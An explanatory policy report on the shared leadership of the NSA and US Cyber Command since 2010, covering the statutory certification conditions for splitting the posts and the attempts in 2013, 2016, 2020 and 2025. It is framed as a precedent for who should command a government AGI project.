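# The joint leadership of the NSA and US Cyber Command as a precedent for command of an AGI project

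## What are the two posts, and why did one officer get both?

Since 2010, one US general or admiral at a time has held two posts, Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and Commander of US Cyber Command. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, and Cyber Command runs the military's operations in computer networks, including attacks. The arrangement is usually called the "dual hat". Joshua Rudd, an Army general, holds both posts now. The Senate confirmed him in March 2026 by 71 votes to 29, according to The Record's *Rudd confirmed to head NSA, Cyber Command after near year-long vacancy*.

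A government that built very capable AI would have to decide whether to combine the same two kinds of power. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and an AGI project is a hypothetical programme, run or directed by a government, to build it. The resulting systems could presumably find out a great deal about foreign states, companies and private people, and could also act against them. Should one person control both what the systems learn about others and what they do to others? The dual hat is a long-running case of such a combination, with sixteen years of orders, statutes and testimony behind it. (A warning about words: the Trump administration has recently adopted "super intelligence" as its official term for AI in general, as MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) notes, so an official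 "super intelligence" programme need not be an AGI project.)

### The two organisations

The NSA is the older and larger body. The Heritage Foundation, in *Should Cyber Command and the NSA Have Separate Leadership?*, dates the agency's main mission, the secret collection of intelligence, to 1952. The NSA specialises in signals intelligence, which is gathered from communications and other electronic signals. It also manages the encryption that keeps foreign states out of the government's sensitive networks. It probably employs more than 30,000 soldiers and civilians, which would make it bigger than the CIA, according to Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026). One of its units, Tailored Access Operations, breaks into the most difficult foreign targets and occasionally attacks them.

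The NSA belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, so its director has two superiors. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Defense pertaining to National Intelligence Program* (2020) puts the Secretary of Defense in charge of the department's intelligence agencies, but "in consultation with" the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the intelligence community and advises the President on intelligence. The same section requires the Secretary to run signals intelligence through the NSA unless the President or the National Security Council directs otherwise. Infobae reports that Rudd answers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and to the DNI, Jay Clayton.

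Cyber Command is a combatant command, meaning a military command with operational control of forces. It defends the Pentagon's networks, carries out cyber operations in support of other commanders' campaigns, and defends the country against foreign attacks through cyberspace. Its orders come from the President through the Secretary of Defense, and the DNI is not in that chain. The U.S. Code's *Unified combatant command for cyber operations* requires the commander to hold four-star rank, for which the President needs the Senate's consent. A civilian official, the Principal Cyber Advisor, has authority over the command's administration and equipment, but Congress excluded operational decisions from that authority. The section does not require the commander to direct the NSA as well. The executive branch created the joint post, and Congress later made it hard to undo.

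### One intrusion, two kinds of authority

Spying on a computer network and attacking it take nearly the same work and skills until the last step. Suppose American operators have entered a foreign army's network, stolen an administrator's password, hidden a program on a server and worked out which machines matter. They can now copy messages for months, which is espionage, or wipe the machines tomorrow, which is an attack. An article in The Cipher Brief on the campaign against Islamic State (ISIS) uses the field's terms for the two, computer network exploitation and computer network attack. In that campaign, Cyber Command wanted to disrupt the group's communications, while intelligence officers had reason to keep collecting from the same networks.

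American law nevertheless treats the two uses differently. Title 10 of the US Code deals with the armed forces. Title 50 deals with war and national defence and contains much of the law on intelligence. Officials use "Title 10" as shorthand for military authority and "Title 50" for intelligence authority. The label affects who may order an operation and which committees of Congress hear about it.

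This shorthand is rather loose. *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate* (Chesney 2012) begins with the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Navy SEALs carried out the raid, but the use of military personnel and weapons did not settle its legal character. Leon Panetta, then Director of the CIA, told a television interviewer that it had been a "title 50" operation and that he had therefore exercised overall command.

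Lawyers disagree about how much of this is a real problem. Wall (2011) argued that the Secretary of Defense already holds authority under both titles, that the two support each other, and that an operation under military command on the Secretary's order is a military operation rather than an intelligence activity. He mostly blamed Congress and its "antiquated" oversight structure. Watford (2024), in *A New Framework for Cyber Operations*, takes the problem more seriously, at least for cyber operations, which he thinks dissolve the line between military and intelligence activity. He proposes reaffirming the military's authority to collect cyber intelligence and giving the armed services committees oversight of that work. Both proposals would strengthen the Pentagon's position, and the intelligence committees would probably object.

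In 2018 Congress amended the law on military cyber operations to cover clandestine ones expressly, according to the notes in the U.S. Code (2021), so secrecy alone does not make an operation intelligence work. But Cyber Command's own statute does not authorize any activity that would require notice to the intelligence committees if the Defense Department carried it out as intelligence. The command needs another legal basis for such activities.

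An officer with both posts can therefore use both kinds of authority, though not interchangeably. The officer acts as commander when ordering the foreign army's server wiped, and as director when ordering its messages copied for national intelligence. On paper, the dual hat keeps the two authorities legally separate, but it removes the need for two people to agree.

### The founding of Cyber Command

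The Pentagon had been reorganising its network units for a decade before it created Cyber Command. According to the Heritage Foundation, it moved all of its cyber operations to Space Command in 2000 and then, when that command dissolved two years later, to Strategic Command, which was responsible for nuclear forces. By 2009 Strategic Command had one unit for defending networks and another for attacking them. Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, merged the two into Cyber Command. His order of 23 June 2009, *Establishment of a Subordinate Unified U.S. Cyber Command Under U.S. Strategic Command*, placed the new command under Strategic Command. In the same order he announced that he would ask the President to make the NSA director's job a joint post with four-star rank.

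Gates did not explain in the order why the NSA's director should have the new command. He wrote that the Pentagon needed a command with "the required technical capability", and he named Fort Meade in Maryland, the NSA's home, as the preferred site. The likely reason is that the NSA already had people who could break into foreign networks, along with the tools, the infrastructure and existing access to such networks, while a new headquarters had little of this. In its first years the command borrowed staff, equipment and other resources from the agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). *The Evolution of CYBERCOM* (2017), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that the President appointed the NSA's director to get the command running quickly.

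GAO describes dual-hatting as common practice in the Defense Department, and Gates's own order ended another instance of it. Until then, the officer who ran the Defense Information Systems Agency, which provides the Pentagon's communications networks, had also commanded the unit that defended them. The order moved that unit's mission to Cyber Command. So Gates may well have seen the NSA arrangement as ordinary administration. But it combined spying with attack, and a spy and an attacker often want different things from a network, whereas a network's provider and its defender want much the same thing.

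His order also split the two jobs temporarily if the NSA director's post fell vacant. Cyber Command's deputy commander would lead the command, and the NSA's deputy director would lead the agency, until a new general or admiral arrived. Gates evidently thought the two organisations could function under separate heads for at least a short time. But when the joint post fell vacant in April 2025, Lt. Gen. William Hartman led both organisations in an acting capacity for almost a year, The Record reported.

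Gates wanted the command to begin work by October 2009, but it began on 21 May 2010. U.S. Strategic Command's *Full Operational Capability (FOC) of US Cyber Command (USCYBERCOM)* (2010), a September memorandum to Gates, attributes the delay to the dual hat itself, because the Senate first had to confirm Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, in the new job. The memorandum also recommends declaring the command fully operational only once it could perform its missions, which suggests some worry that the command would be declared ready too early.

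### Was it meant to be temporary?

The common account is that the command was meant to rely on the NSA's resources while it developed, and then get its own leader. Most of the evidence for this is retrospective. Gates's order sets no end date for the joint post and no conditions for ending it. The clearest statement of the idea came seven years later. In *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2017*, President Obama (2016) wrote that the dual hat had once been appropriate for a "fledgling" command that needed the NSA's capabilities and expertise, but that the command had since matured and the two organisations should now have separate leaders.

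The president's statement fits both a plan to separate the posts eventually and GAO's account of the hurry in 2010. But he might have written the same thing if he had recently decided on a split and wanted to present it as the natural next step. If officials intended a separation from the start, they left it out of the founding order, and no one in office at the time had a deadline for carrying it out.

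Obama argued for separating the posts when he signed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2017, the yearly defence law. The act barred the Secretary of Defense from ending the dual hat until he and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had certified that certain conditions were met. Obama objected to this restriction, but he supported in principle the act's elevation of Cyber Command to a full combatant command. President Trump ordered the elevation in August 2017 and it took effect in 2018, but later attempts to separate the posts failed.

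Obama had wanted to promote Cyber Command and separate it from the NSA together, but only the promotion happened. Until 2018 the head of Cyber Command reported to another four-star officer, the head of Strategic Command. Since then the head of Cyber Command, who also directs the NSA, has reported on military operations directly to the Secretary of Defense.

### What the command has become

Cyber Command has grown since 2010, when it was a small headquarters. Its operational arm is the Cyber Mission Force, whose teams come from the military services. Some teams watch and block foreign hackers, others carry out operations for regional commanders or defend military networks, and support teams provide analysis and planning. The force reached full capacity in 2018 with 133 teams and around 6,200 people, and in 2022 the Pentagon received authority to add up to 14 more teams, according to the Congressional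 Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026). Not counting the command's headquarters staff, those 6,200 people equal about a fifth of the NSA's estimated workforce.

The Pentagon has requested $7.7 billion for cyberspace operations in fiscal year 2027, including $4.1 billion for Cyber Command. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, Rudd (2026) said the command already had budgetary control over nearly $4 billion, and he listed powers over training and purchasing that normally belong to a military service. AI is a small but fast-growing part of the command's request. The command sought $138 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in fiscal 2027, up from $5 million in fiscal 2026, as Matishak (2026) reported in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*.

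### Shared leadership and shared infrastructure

The NSA and Cyber Command have the same leader, and they also share resources such as staff, tools, buildings and access to foreign networks. Either arrangement can end while the other continues.

Obama wanted the NSA and Cyber Command to have separate leaders but keep using the "shared capabilities" that had grown up under the dual hat, with the NSA supporting the command through a transition. GAO suggested doing this by putting their collaboration into formal agreements. This would not be unusual, since the NSA, which Rudd describes as a combat support agency, serves other combatant commands without sharing its director with them.

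GAO also suggested that the command build more capabilities of its own, which it could do while one officer kept both posts. The command has been doing something like this. In 2022 Congress had the Pentagon set up an office inside Cyber Command to manage the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, the suite of systems that the command uses for its missions. But the statute lists the NSA's Capabilities Directorate among the places the office should draw its experts from, so having its own equipment has not made the command independent of NSA staff.

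Cyber Command would be in trouble if it lost the NSA's tools tomorrow, but that is a reason not to divide the infrastructure. It counts against dividing the leadership only if a separate NSA director would lend the tools less readily, or more slowly, than one who also ran Cyber Command. That is quite plausible, but a written agreement might change how the two officials behaved. In an AGI project, too, an intelligence agency and a military command could share models and data centres under two different heads, or one head could control two separate sets of machines.

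Both ties are still in place at Fort Meade, though the second may be about to change. In September 2026 Rudd began reorganising the NSA into five "mission centers", including one for AI and another for combat support. Matishak (2026) reports in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that the two organisations still share resources and a campus, and that it is unclear how the reorganisation will affect their relationship.

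## What must be certified before the posts can be split?

Rudd's reorganisation moves work within the NSA, but taking the agency away from the head of Cyber Command would need more than an internal order. Under section 1642 of the FY2017 NDAA, the restriction Obama objected to, the Defense Secretary and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must both certify first that a split would not put Cyber Command's military effectiveness at "unacceptable" risk, and that six more specific conditions hold. Chesney's *Ending the “Dual-Hat” Arrangement for NSA and Cyber Command?* (2020) sets out the six conditions and Congress's 2019 changes to them.

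### The six conditions

To see how the conditions apply, suppose again that American operators are inside a foreign army's network, reading its messages and able to wipe its machines.

The first condition concerns infrastructure, meaning the servers, connections and software through which operators reach a target without showing where they come from. If Cyber Command used servers it shared with the NSA to wipe the foreign army's machines, the army's investigators might follow the trail to the NSA's other operations. FedScoop's *Cyber Command and NSA still working to meet measures necessary to split* reports that opponents of the dual hat raise this danger. The condition therefore requires "robust" infrastructure sufficient for the needs of each organisation. In the 2016 wording, it is the only one of the six conditions that mentions the NSA.

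The second condition concerns command and control. Cyber Command must have systems and processes for planning, "deconflicting" and executing military cyber operations. Deconflicting means preventing two organisations from spoiling each other's operations against the same target. For example, before Cyber Command wipes a foreign army's server, someone has to find out whether the NSA is reading messages on it. An officer who runs both organisations can settle the matter personally, whereas two separate leaders would need a procedure that works when they disagree. FedScoop describes a later version of this condition that covers national intelligence operations as well as military ones.

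The third condition is that the tools and weapons used in cyber operations must be sufficient for "required effects". In the example of the foreign army's server, this means software that can wipe it. The original wording did not specify whose tools they had to be, so Cyber Command could arguably have met the condition with software borrowed from the NSA.

The fourth condition requires capabilities for intelligence collection and for "operational preparation of the environment", the military term for work that makes a later attack possible, such as hiding a program on a server months in advance. The command has relied on the NSA most naturally for this preparation.

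Fifth, the command must be able to train its people, test its software and rehearse its missions, presumably on a copy of the foreign army's network rather than the real one. Finally, the Cyber Mission Force must have reached full operational capability.

Most of this language is open to interpretation. "Robust" and "sufficient" are not defined numerically, so two experienced officials could inspect the same servers and disagree about whether they qualify. Only the sixth condition, as Congress first wrote it, referred to a milestone that the Pentagon would announce anyway.

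### Two signatures and no deadline

A split is lawful only if both officials certify that all six conditions have been met. Either official can therefore block a split by doing nothing. He does not have to find that a condition is unmet, or even review the conditions.

The Chairman gains the most from this rule. He is the President's senior military adviser and commands no forces. The Secretary can ignore his advice on most questions of organisation, but cannot split the posts without his agreement. In December 2020, an acting Secretary of Defense wanted a split and needed the Chairman, Gen. Mark Milley, to agree.

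The Secretary may end the dual hat if both officials certify, but he does not have to. If neither certifies, the dual hat continues and nobody has to justify it, so the burden of proof is entirely on those who want two leaders.

There also seems to be no deadline. Chesney's account of the section and its amendments mentions neither a date by which the Pentagon must meet the conditions nor one on which the restriction lapses. He reported in December 2020 that the two officials had issued no certification, four years after Congress had asked for one, and almost six years later the posts are still joined. An expiry date would eventually have forced Congress to vote on the dual hat again. Under section 1642, one officer keeps both jobs if neither the Pentagon nor Congress acts.

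The certification requirement strongly protects the dual hat when the Secretary and the Chairman disagree, but much less when they agree, because its loose wording would let them, if willing, certify a command that others thought unready. The President also chooses both officials.

The officer who holds both posts also influences how quickly Cyber Command meets the conditions. Chesney's summary of the debate includes the argument for separation that the command will never mature while it can rely on the NSA's infrastructure and tools. If that is right, the dual hat delays the progress that would allow it to end. The evidence is mixed. Gen. Paul Nakasone, who then held both posts, told the House intelligence committee that shared infrastructure and other dependencies had decreased, FedScoop reported. So the command was making some progress under a joint leader, even one who told the same hearing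 that he saw a single leader as an advantage. But he was describing his own organisations, and he credited the decision to separate the infrastructures to people who had made it before he took command.

### Why Congress stepped in, and why Obama objected

By late 2016 some officials in the Obama administration wanted to end the dual hat, but Congress blocked them in the defence bill, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Chesney writes that members of the two armed services committees worried that a hasty separation would leave the country with a Cyber Command not ready to fight. FedScoop similarly reports that Congress had heard rumours of an imminent split and thought it premature.

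This was a reasonable worry at the time. The Cyber Mission Force was still two years from full capability, and a new NSA director with no stake in Cyber Command might have taken back the staff and equipment it had borrowed from the agency.

In his signing statement, Obama objected that decisions about setting up combatant commands belonged to the executive branch. He also complained of "unnecessary and bureaucratic administrative burdens", as quoted by ExecutiveGov, at a time when cyber threats called for agility in organising the country's defences. In that passage he wrote about what Congress should do and did not claim that the restriction was unconstitutional. The restriction became law when he signed the bill.

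Obama and Congress were partly arguing about different things. He wanted freedom to reorganise quickly, and Congress wanted assurance that a reorganisation would not leave the command short of tools and access. A restriction lasting two or three years could have satisfied both reasonably well. But the 2016 restriction has no end date, so it still limits the Secretary of Defense ten years later, when the command is far larger.

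His complaint about agility also holds up only in part. The restriction does prevent a quick split, but later holders of both posts, including Nakasone, have also appealed to speed, arguing that the dual hat lets the two organisations act quickly.

### How the test became harder

The Cyber Mission Force reached full operational capability in 2018. On the 2016 wording, that satisfied the sixth condition. At the end of the following year Congress rewrote it, in section 1636 of the FY2020 NDAA. Full capability was no longer enough, and the force must now also have "demonstrated the capacity" to carry out the Pentagon's cyber missions. Chesney reproduces the three that Congress named:

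- national-level missions, including the deterrence and disruption of hostile cyber activity;
- the defence of the Pentagon's own network;
- support for other combatant commands, including the targeting of an enemy's military assets.

Section 1636 changed the condition on tools as well. It added "accesses", meaning footholds operators already have in foreign networks, like the hidden program on the foreign army's server. It also required that Cyber Command be able to acquire or develop tools, weapons and accesses for itself. A command that borrowed all of these from the NSA might have passed under the 2016 wording but would fail now.

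There is a good case that the first version of the test was too weak. The timing of the change and the committees' reluctance to see a split could also suggest that Congress made the test harder because the command was close to passing it. But full operational capability describes only whether units have the people, training and equipment they are supposed to have. It does not show that they can do the job, and four years after the milestone Congress evidently doubted that they could. In a December 2022 provision, recorded in the notes to the U.S. Code, Congress ordered a plan to correct "readiness shortfalls" in the force. The provision singled out a few "key work roles": people who gain access to networks, build the tools, or analyse what an intrusion has opened up. The rewritten tools condition requires these same skills. Congress assigned the plan to the heads of the military departments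 and to the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman, the two officials who would have to certify the force's readiness.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but deserves less weight. The Congressional Research Service reports that in June 2026 a commission organised by two Washington research institutes found the force's present structure "insufficient" for the threats facing the country. The commission's stated purpose was to recommend how to organise a new military service for cyberspace, so it was unlikely to report that the existing force was doing well.

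Progress on the tools condition is hard to judge from outside. The command has significant authority to buy its own equipment, but FedScoop describes that authority as "still maturing". The 2022 provision on the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, in the notes to the U.S. Code, requires the Pentagon to transfer the architecture's programmes from the military services to the command by December 2027. It also ordered a review of how far the capabilities of the command and the NSA should be "joint, mutually available, integrated, or interoperable". Congress had therefore required the command to be able to equip itself without having decided how separate its equipment should be from the NSA's.

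Section 1642 makes a certain degree of independence a condition of a split, but it does not order the NSA and Cyber Command to disentangle their operations. A Secretary who never wants a split never has to meet the condition. News coverage sometimes misses this. Axios' *Lawmakers force NSA and Cyber Command to weigh divorce* describes the two organisations as disentangling their most critical operations since 2016 "as required by Congress".

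### What the Pentagon has to report

Congress has also separately required information about the relationship between the NSA and Cyber Command. Section 1648 of the FY2018 NDAA required a single report on progress towards the conditions. The FY2020 act added biannual briefings from the Secretary of Defense and the DNI, although section 1642 gives the DNI no part in the certification. Section 1556 of the FY2023 act then called for an annual briefing by the Secretary on the relationship, a requirement that Axios reported would run through 2028.

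None of these duties requires anyone to make a decision. A Secretary can report every year that the command has met four of the six conditions, or all six, without ending the dual hat. When the push for a split came in December 2020, Chesney wrote that Congress should have insisted on far more frequent briefings and documents about each certification. His complaint seems fair, because if Congress has only a general account of how the two organisations work together, it will find it hard to tell whether a certification is honest or was made for convenience.

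Congress did once ask directly whether joint leadership works. The FY2023 act ordered a study, due by June 2024, of how the military services supply forces to Cyber Command. The long list of items to study, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code, included "whether or how" the duties of the two posts, when held by one person, "enable each respective organization". Congress left room for the answer that they do not, but it was asking about usefulness, as part of a study on staffing.

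### What the conditions do not measure

The six conditions and the general test of risk all concern whether Cyber Command could fight without the NSA's director in charge of it. On their face, they do not cover civil liberties, although the NSA's surveillance has been central to American arguments about privacy. They also do not cover oversight, such as whether the intelligence and armed services committees each see enough of what a joint leader does, or concentrated power, although FedScoop notes that some opponents of the dual hat argue the two roles are too powerful for one person.

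Suppose a Secretary of Defense became convinced that the officer holding both posts was abusing the combination by using the NSA's collection for purposes that only a military commander had reason to pursue. The Secretary could recommend that the President replace the officer, but could not lawfully split the posts on that ground unless he and the Chairman could also certify the command's infrastructure, training and tools. The test does not cover the danger of leaving the posts joined. Even if the command easily met all six conditions, every worry about power and privacy would remain, and the Secretary could still leave the posts joined.

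Even the NSA's own interests get little attention. The first condition covers its infrastructure, but the fourth treats intelligence collection as a means of enabling cyber operations, and the general test covers only Cyber Command's military effectiveness. A split could pass if it helped the command but damaged the NSA's collection, or if it helped collection and kept the damage to the command within acceptable limits.

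Congress wrote the conditions to prevent a premature split, and a test of readiness suits that purpose. The committees behind section 1642 oversee the armed forces and were focused on them. Chesney's 2020 summary of the case for separation also dealt only with effectiveness. He listed the size of the combined job, the command's slow maturing, a bias towards intelligence collection, and the benefit of sending adversaries clearer signals. The omission of concentrated power is a reason for caution about using section 1642 as a model for a certification rule in an AGI project, where such power would be a large part of the worry.

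The restriction's long duration shows that Congress did not want Cyber Command to lose the NSA's help too early, but it is weak evidence that Congress considered the dangers of joint leadership and accepted them.

### The 2026 bar on funds

Congress added a second obstacle in the FY2026 NDAA, which the President signed on 18 December 2025. Section 1508 prohibits using funds "to modify the authorities" of Cyber Command's commander, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command* quotes the provision as barring the Pentagon from spending money to "reduce or diminish the responsibilities, authorities, or organizational oversight" of that officer.

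Reporters read this as protecting the dual hat, with varying confidence. The Record wrote that it "effectively preserves" the arrangement, while Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) said that it "appears to preserve" it. CyberScoop wrote only of "barriers" to a split. Political opposition to a split supports their reading. MeriTalk reported that Don Bacon, a Republican member of the House Armed Services Committee, had told a hearing that the armed services committees of both chambers strongly opposed ending the dual hat.

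The quoted words, however, mention neither the NSA nor the dual hat. They can be read as a ban only if the NSA's directorship counts as one of the commander's "responsibilities". The statute on Cyber Command lists the commander's powers at length, and running the NSA is not among them. A Pentagon lawyer who favoured a split could therefore argue that the commander would keep every power the statute gives him and lose only a second job. A lawyer on the other side could reply that a commander who no longer controls the NSA's people and tools plainly has less authority than before, whatever the statute lists. The first argument is closer to the text, though the second is closer to what Congress probably wanted. "Barriers" seems the right word, because officials would hesitate to spend money on a split that a committee might call illegal, but section 1508 does not expressly forbid one, whereas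 section 1642 does.

Senator Mike Rounds introduced an earlier bill with the same aim in July 2025. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2607* (2025) would have barred the use of fiscal 2026 defence funds to "modify, reorganize, or otherwise change" the commander's responsibilities, authorities or command structure from those of 1 June 2025. It did not mention the NSA either, though "command structure" comes nearer to the dual hat than anything in the enacted phrase. The final wording is also looser because it prohibits only reductions, so the Pentagon could still give the commander more power. Section 1508 may share the bill's limit to fiscal 2026 money, as such provisions commonly do. If so, it does not cover funds for the year that began on 1 October 2026, and Congress would have to renew it.

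By November 2026, Congress had not passed a final FY2027 NDAA, so defenders of the dual hat had no renewal to rely on. The House had passed its version, but the Senate had not begun debate because a vote to proceed failed by 50 to 46 in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that work on a negotiated text was under way. After the midterm elections, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain.

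A renewed bar would also depend on the administration's willingness to obey it. *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, published in War on the Rocks, reports that the Trump administration has responded to provisions of the FY2026 act by announcing that it does not believe Congress has the authority to limit its power, or by refusing to comply. The article does not mention section 1508 among the disputed provisions. But these responses go well beyond Obama's objection of 2016, and an administration that took the same view of section 1642 could split the posts without any certification. Congress would then have to respond through appropriations, hearings or, in the extreme case, impeachment.

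## Why have attempts to separate the posts failed?

Congress created the certification rule in December 2016. For the first six years of the dual hat, a president could have ended it by nominating a different person for each post, and Obama nearly did so in 2013.

### 2013: Alexander's retirement

Keith Alexander, the Army general who had run the NSA for more than eight years and Cyber Command since it opened, was due to retire in March 2014. *White House Refuses to Split NSA, CYBERCOM* (Carney, 2013) reported that the White House called this a "natural time" to review the arrangement. The NSA was also facing controversy because Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked documents that revealed how much the agency collected, including data on virtually every phone call Americans made. *White House says no plans to split NSA, Cyber Command* (Strobel, 2013) reported that the White House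 had considered giving the agency its first civilian head to dampen the controversy. A civilian could not also have led Cyber Command, so this would have required splitting the posts.

Some officials, including James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, argued that separate leaders would improve accountability and avoid an undue concentration of power (Nakashima, 2013, *White House to preserve controversial policy on NSA, Cyber Command leadership*). This was the only attempt to separate the posts in which concentrated power was a leading reason.

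Alexander and other senior officials persuaded Obama that the two organisations needed one leader, or the NSA might withhold resources from the command, according to Equipo Nizkor's *Obama moves to split cyberwarfare command from the NSA* (2016), a copy of a Washington Post report. The worry was reasonable, because the command relied on the agency's linguists, analysts and codebreakers, and an NSA director whose superiors judged him only on intelligence would have had little reason to lend his best people. But the Secretary of Defense had authority over both organisations and could have ordered the NSA to help. One unnamed official told the Post that Obama was making a mistake, because the two could have kept working closely under different heads.

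The White House announced on 13 December that the posts would stay together. Its spokeswoman, Caitlin Hayden, said that separate leaders would need "elaborate procedures" to coordinate their work and might build the same capabilities twice. Adm. Mike Rogers took over both jobs in 2014.

The White House kept one leader to avoid the procedures Hayden had cited, which also removed much of the reason to develop them. But three years later, Congress made procedures of this kind, for planning and deconflicting operations, a condition of any split.

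### 2016: Carter, McCain and the plan Trump inherited

By September 2016 Ash Carter, the Secretary of Defense, had joined Clapper in backing a split. Nakashima (2016), in *Obama to be Urged to Split Cyberwar Command from NSA*, gave their reasons: the two missions were fundamentally different, spies and military hackers should not compete to use the same networks, and the job was too big for one person. Carter also believed that the NSA's wish to keep collecting intelligence had at times stopped the military from attacking Islamic State's networks, according to Baldor (2017), in *U.S. to create the independent U.S. Cyber Command, split off from NSA*. He wanted Rogers removed as well.

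John McCain, the Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, learned of the plan from press reports and was furious. At the committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Encryption and Cyber Matters* (2016), he complained that the administration had again decided a major matter without consulting Congress, and he asked what had changed since it rejected the same idea in 2013. He threatened that if the administration split the posts prematurely, he would oppose any nominee for NSA director whom the President had not also nominated to lead Cyber Command. The threat relied on the Senate's existing power over appointments and required no new law.

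CIO's *McCain opposes splitting NSA, Cyber Command* reported that McCain asked Rogers whether keeping the dual hat was still his professional military advice, and Rogers said yes. A year earlier, Rogers had called the arrangement the right thing "for now" and acknowledged that it might not be permanent. Even so, Rogers, a serving admiral, had publicly disagreed with a plan that his own Secretary reportedly backed.

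Congress then put the certification rule into the defence bill. Obama signed the bill four weeks before leaving office, and the next administration inherited the "phased" transition that the Pentagon and Clapper's office had prepared.

Jim Mattis, Trump's first Defense Secretary, endorsed much of the plan, Baldor reported, and by July 2017 officials had an Army general in mind for Cyber Command and were considering a civilian for the NSA. Yet some of them doubted that the command could fight without the agency's staff and equipment. Jim Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thought a split was inevitable but on "a very slow glide path". He pointed out that the NSA employed 300 leading mathematicians, whom a new organisation could not easily duplicate. When Trump elevated the command in August, Pentagon official Kenneth Rapuano called the split "a separate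 decision that has not been made yet", according to Boyer and Muñoz (2017).

In 2018 Nakasone succeeded Rogers in both posts. The plan seems to have lapsed without anyone formally rejecting it, though 2017 was probably the best chance of a split since 2013, because the Secretary was sympathetic and had most of a presidential term to carry it out. The new law probably contributed, since the Cyber Mission Force did not reach full capability until 2018 and Mattis could not honestly have certified all six conditions in 2017.

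### December 2020: Miller's plan

After losing the November 2020 election, Trump dismissed his Defense Secretary and made Christopher Miller acting secretary. In mid-December, with about a month left in Trump's term, Miller's office sent the Joint Chiefs a proposal to split the posts, according to Defense One's *Trump Officials Deliver Plan to Split Up Cyber Command, NSA*.

Unnamed officials gave two explanations. One, who defended the plan, told Defense One that a secretary with little time left could take on disputes that a normal one would avoid. This official expected the split to take six to twelve months, so the next administration could reverse it, but thought the order would at least push Cyber Command to stop depending on the NSA. Others suspected that Trump was preparing to remove Nakasone from one or both jobs. Federal agencies had just discovered a huge hacking campaign against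 their networks, and Trump was reportedly frustrated with how officials had handled it. Both explanations could be true, and the timing gave Congress reason to suspect the second.

Adam Smith, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, protested to Miller and to Gen. Mark Milley, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He called the two organisations "uniquely intertwined" and warned of grave harm if they were separated during a major attack. In a passage that Chesney quotes, he also complained that the Pentagon was acting without consulting Congress or meeting the legal conditions.

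The attempt got no further than Milley. The Record later wrote that Trump "was rebuffed by military brass". Government Executive's *Splitting NSA, CyberCom Now Could Reduce Military Access to Intelligence, Milley Says* (2021) reports that Milley told reporters in March 2021, with Biden in office, that the criteria for a split had not yet been met. Neither account describes a formal refusal, but Milley could have blocked the split without one by leaving the certification unsigned until Inauguration Day.

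He was not a neutral judge either, since he had told Congress in 2019 that the dual hat was working and should stay. His explanation in 2021 focused on the danger that a split would interrupt the signals intelligence that the armed forces receive from the NSA every day. That was a reasonable concern for a general, but the six conditions barely cover it. An official whose signature the law requires can withhold it for reasons that the law does not list.

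### 2025: a split dropped as too much trouble

Trump's return to office revived the idea of a split. Project 2025, a conservative policy blueprint for his second term, called for one, and advisers on his transition team considered it, according to The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader as officials shelve plan*. In April 2025 Trump fired Gen. Timothy Haugh, who held both posts. The White House then planned to appoint a new deputy director at the NSA, study the joint leadership, and either nominate one officer for both jobs or choose a new commander for Cyber Command and the NSA's first civilian director.

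According to The Record's sources, by September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, had concluded that separating the posts was not worth attempting. The three believed it would take up to three years to dissolve the arrangement and another three to put the organisations fully back together. The administration apparently never recorded the decision in a presidential memorandum, and a White House official said only that it had made no long-term decision. Hegseth, who had earlier promised to end the "debate", told senators in June that he was keeping the status quo but reserved the right to review it.

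Six years is longer than a presidential term, so Trump would have faced the disruption while a successor got most of the benefit. But the estimate deserves some caution because it comes from unnamed people describing what senior officials believed, and they did not explain its basis. It is also far longer than the six to twelve months that Miller's defender expected in 2020. The two figures probably measure different things. A president could appoint a second leader and move the necessary authority within a year, but dividing the shared staff, networks and tools, and replacing whatever each side lost, could well take six years. If officials in 2025 assumed that separate leaders required separate resources, they may have rejected a full split without considering Obama's less expensive proposal, under which separate leaders would have shared resources.

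The Record gives as a second reason that the administration was pleased with Hartman, the acting head of both organisations, whom Trump then intended to nominate. This can explain only part of what happened, because in December Trump nominated Joshua Rudd instead, again for both posts. He signed the defence act with the new bar on reducing the commander's authority the same day.

### Rudd's review

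At his confirmation hearing in January 2026, Rudd promised to keep the dual hat under continuous review and give objective advice on its future, MeriTalk reported. Tommy Tuberville, a Republican senator, urged him to examine whether it still met the country's needs. But Rudd also called it "a very effective construct" at the hearing. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee, he warned that without the dual hat, intelligence priorities and cyber operations could diverge and decisions could slow down, according to IANS's *NSA nominee urges speed, integration in US cyber defence*. He accepted that it needed review as the command matured.

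The promise was modest, because Rudd would be reviewing an arrangement he had already praised and would lose one of his jobs if he found against it. The change he had announced by September, six months after his confirmation, was the reorganisation inside the NSA.

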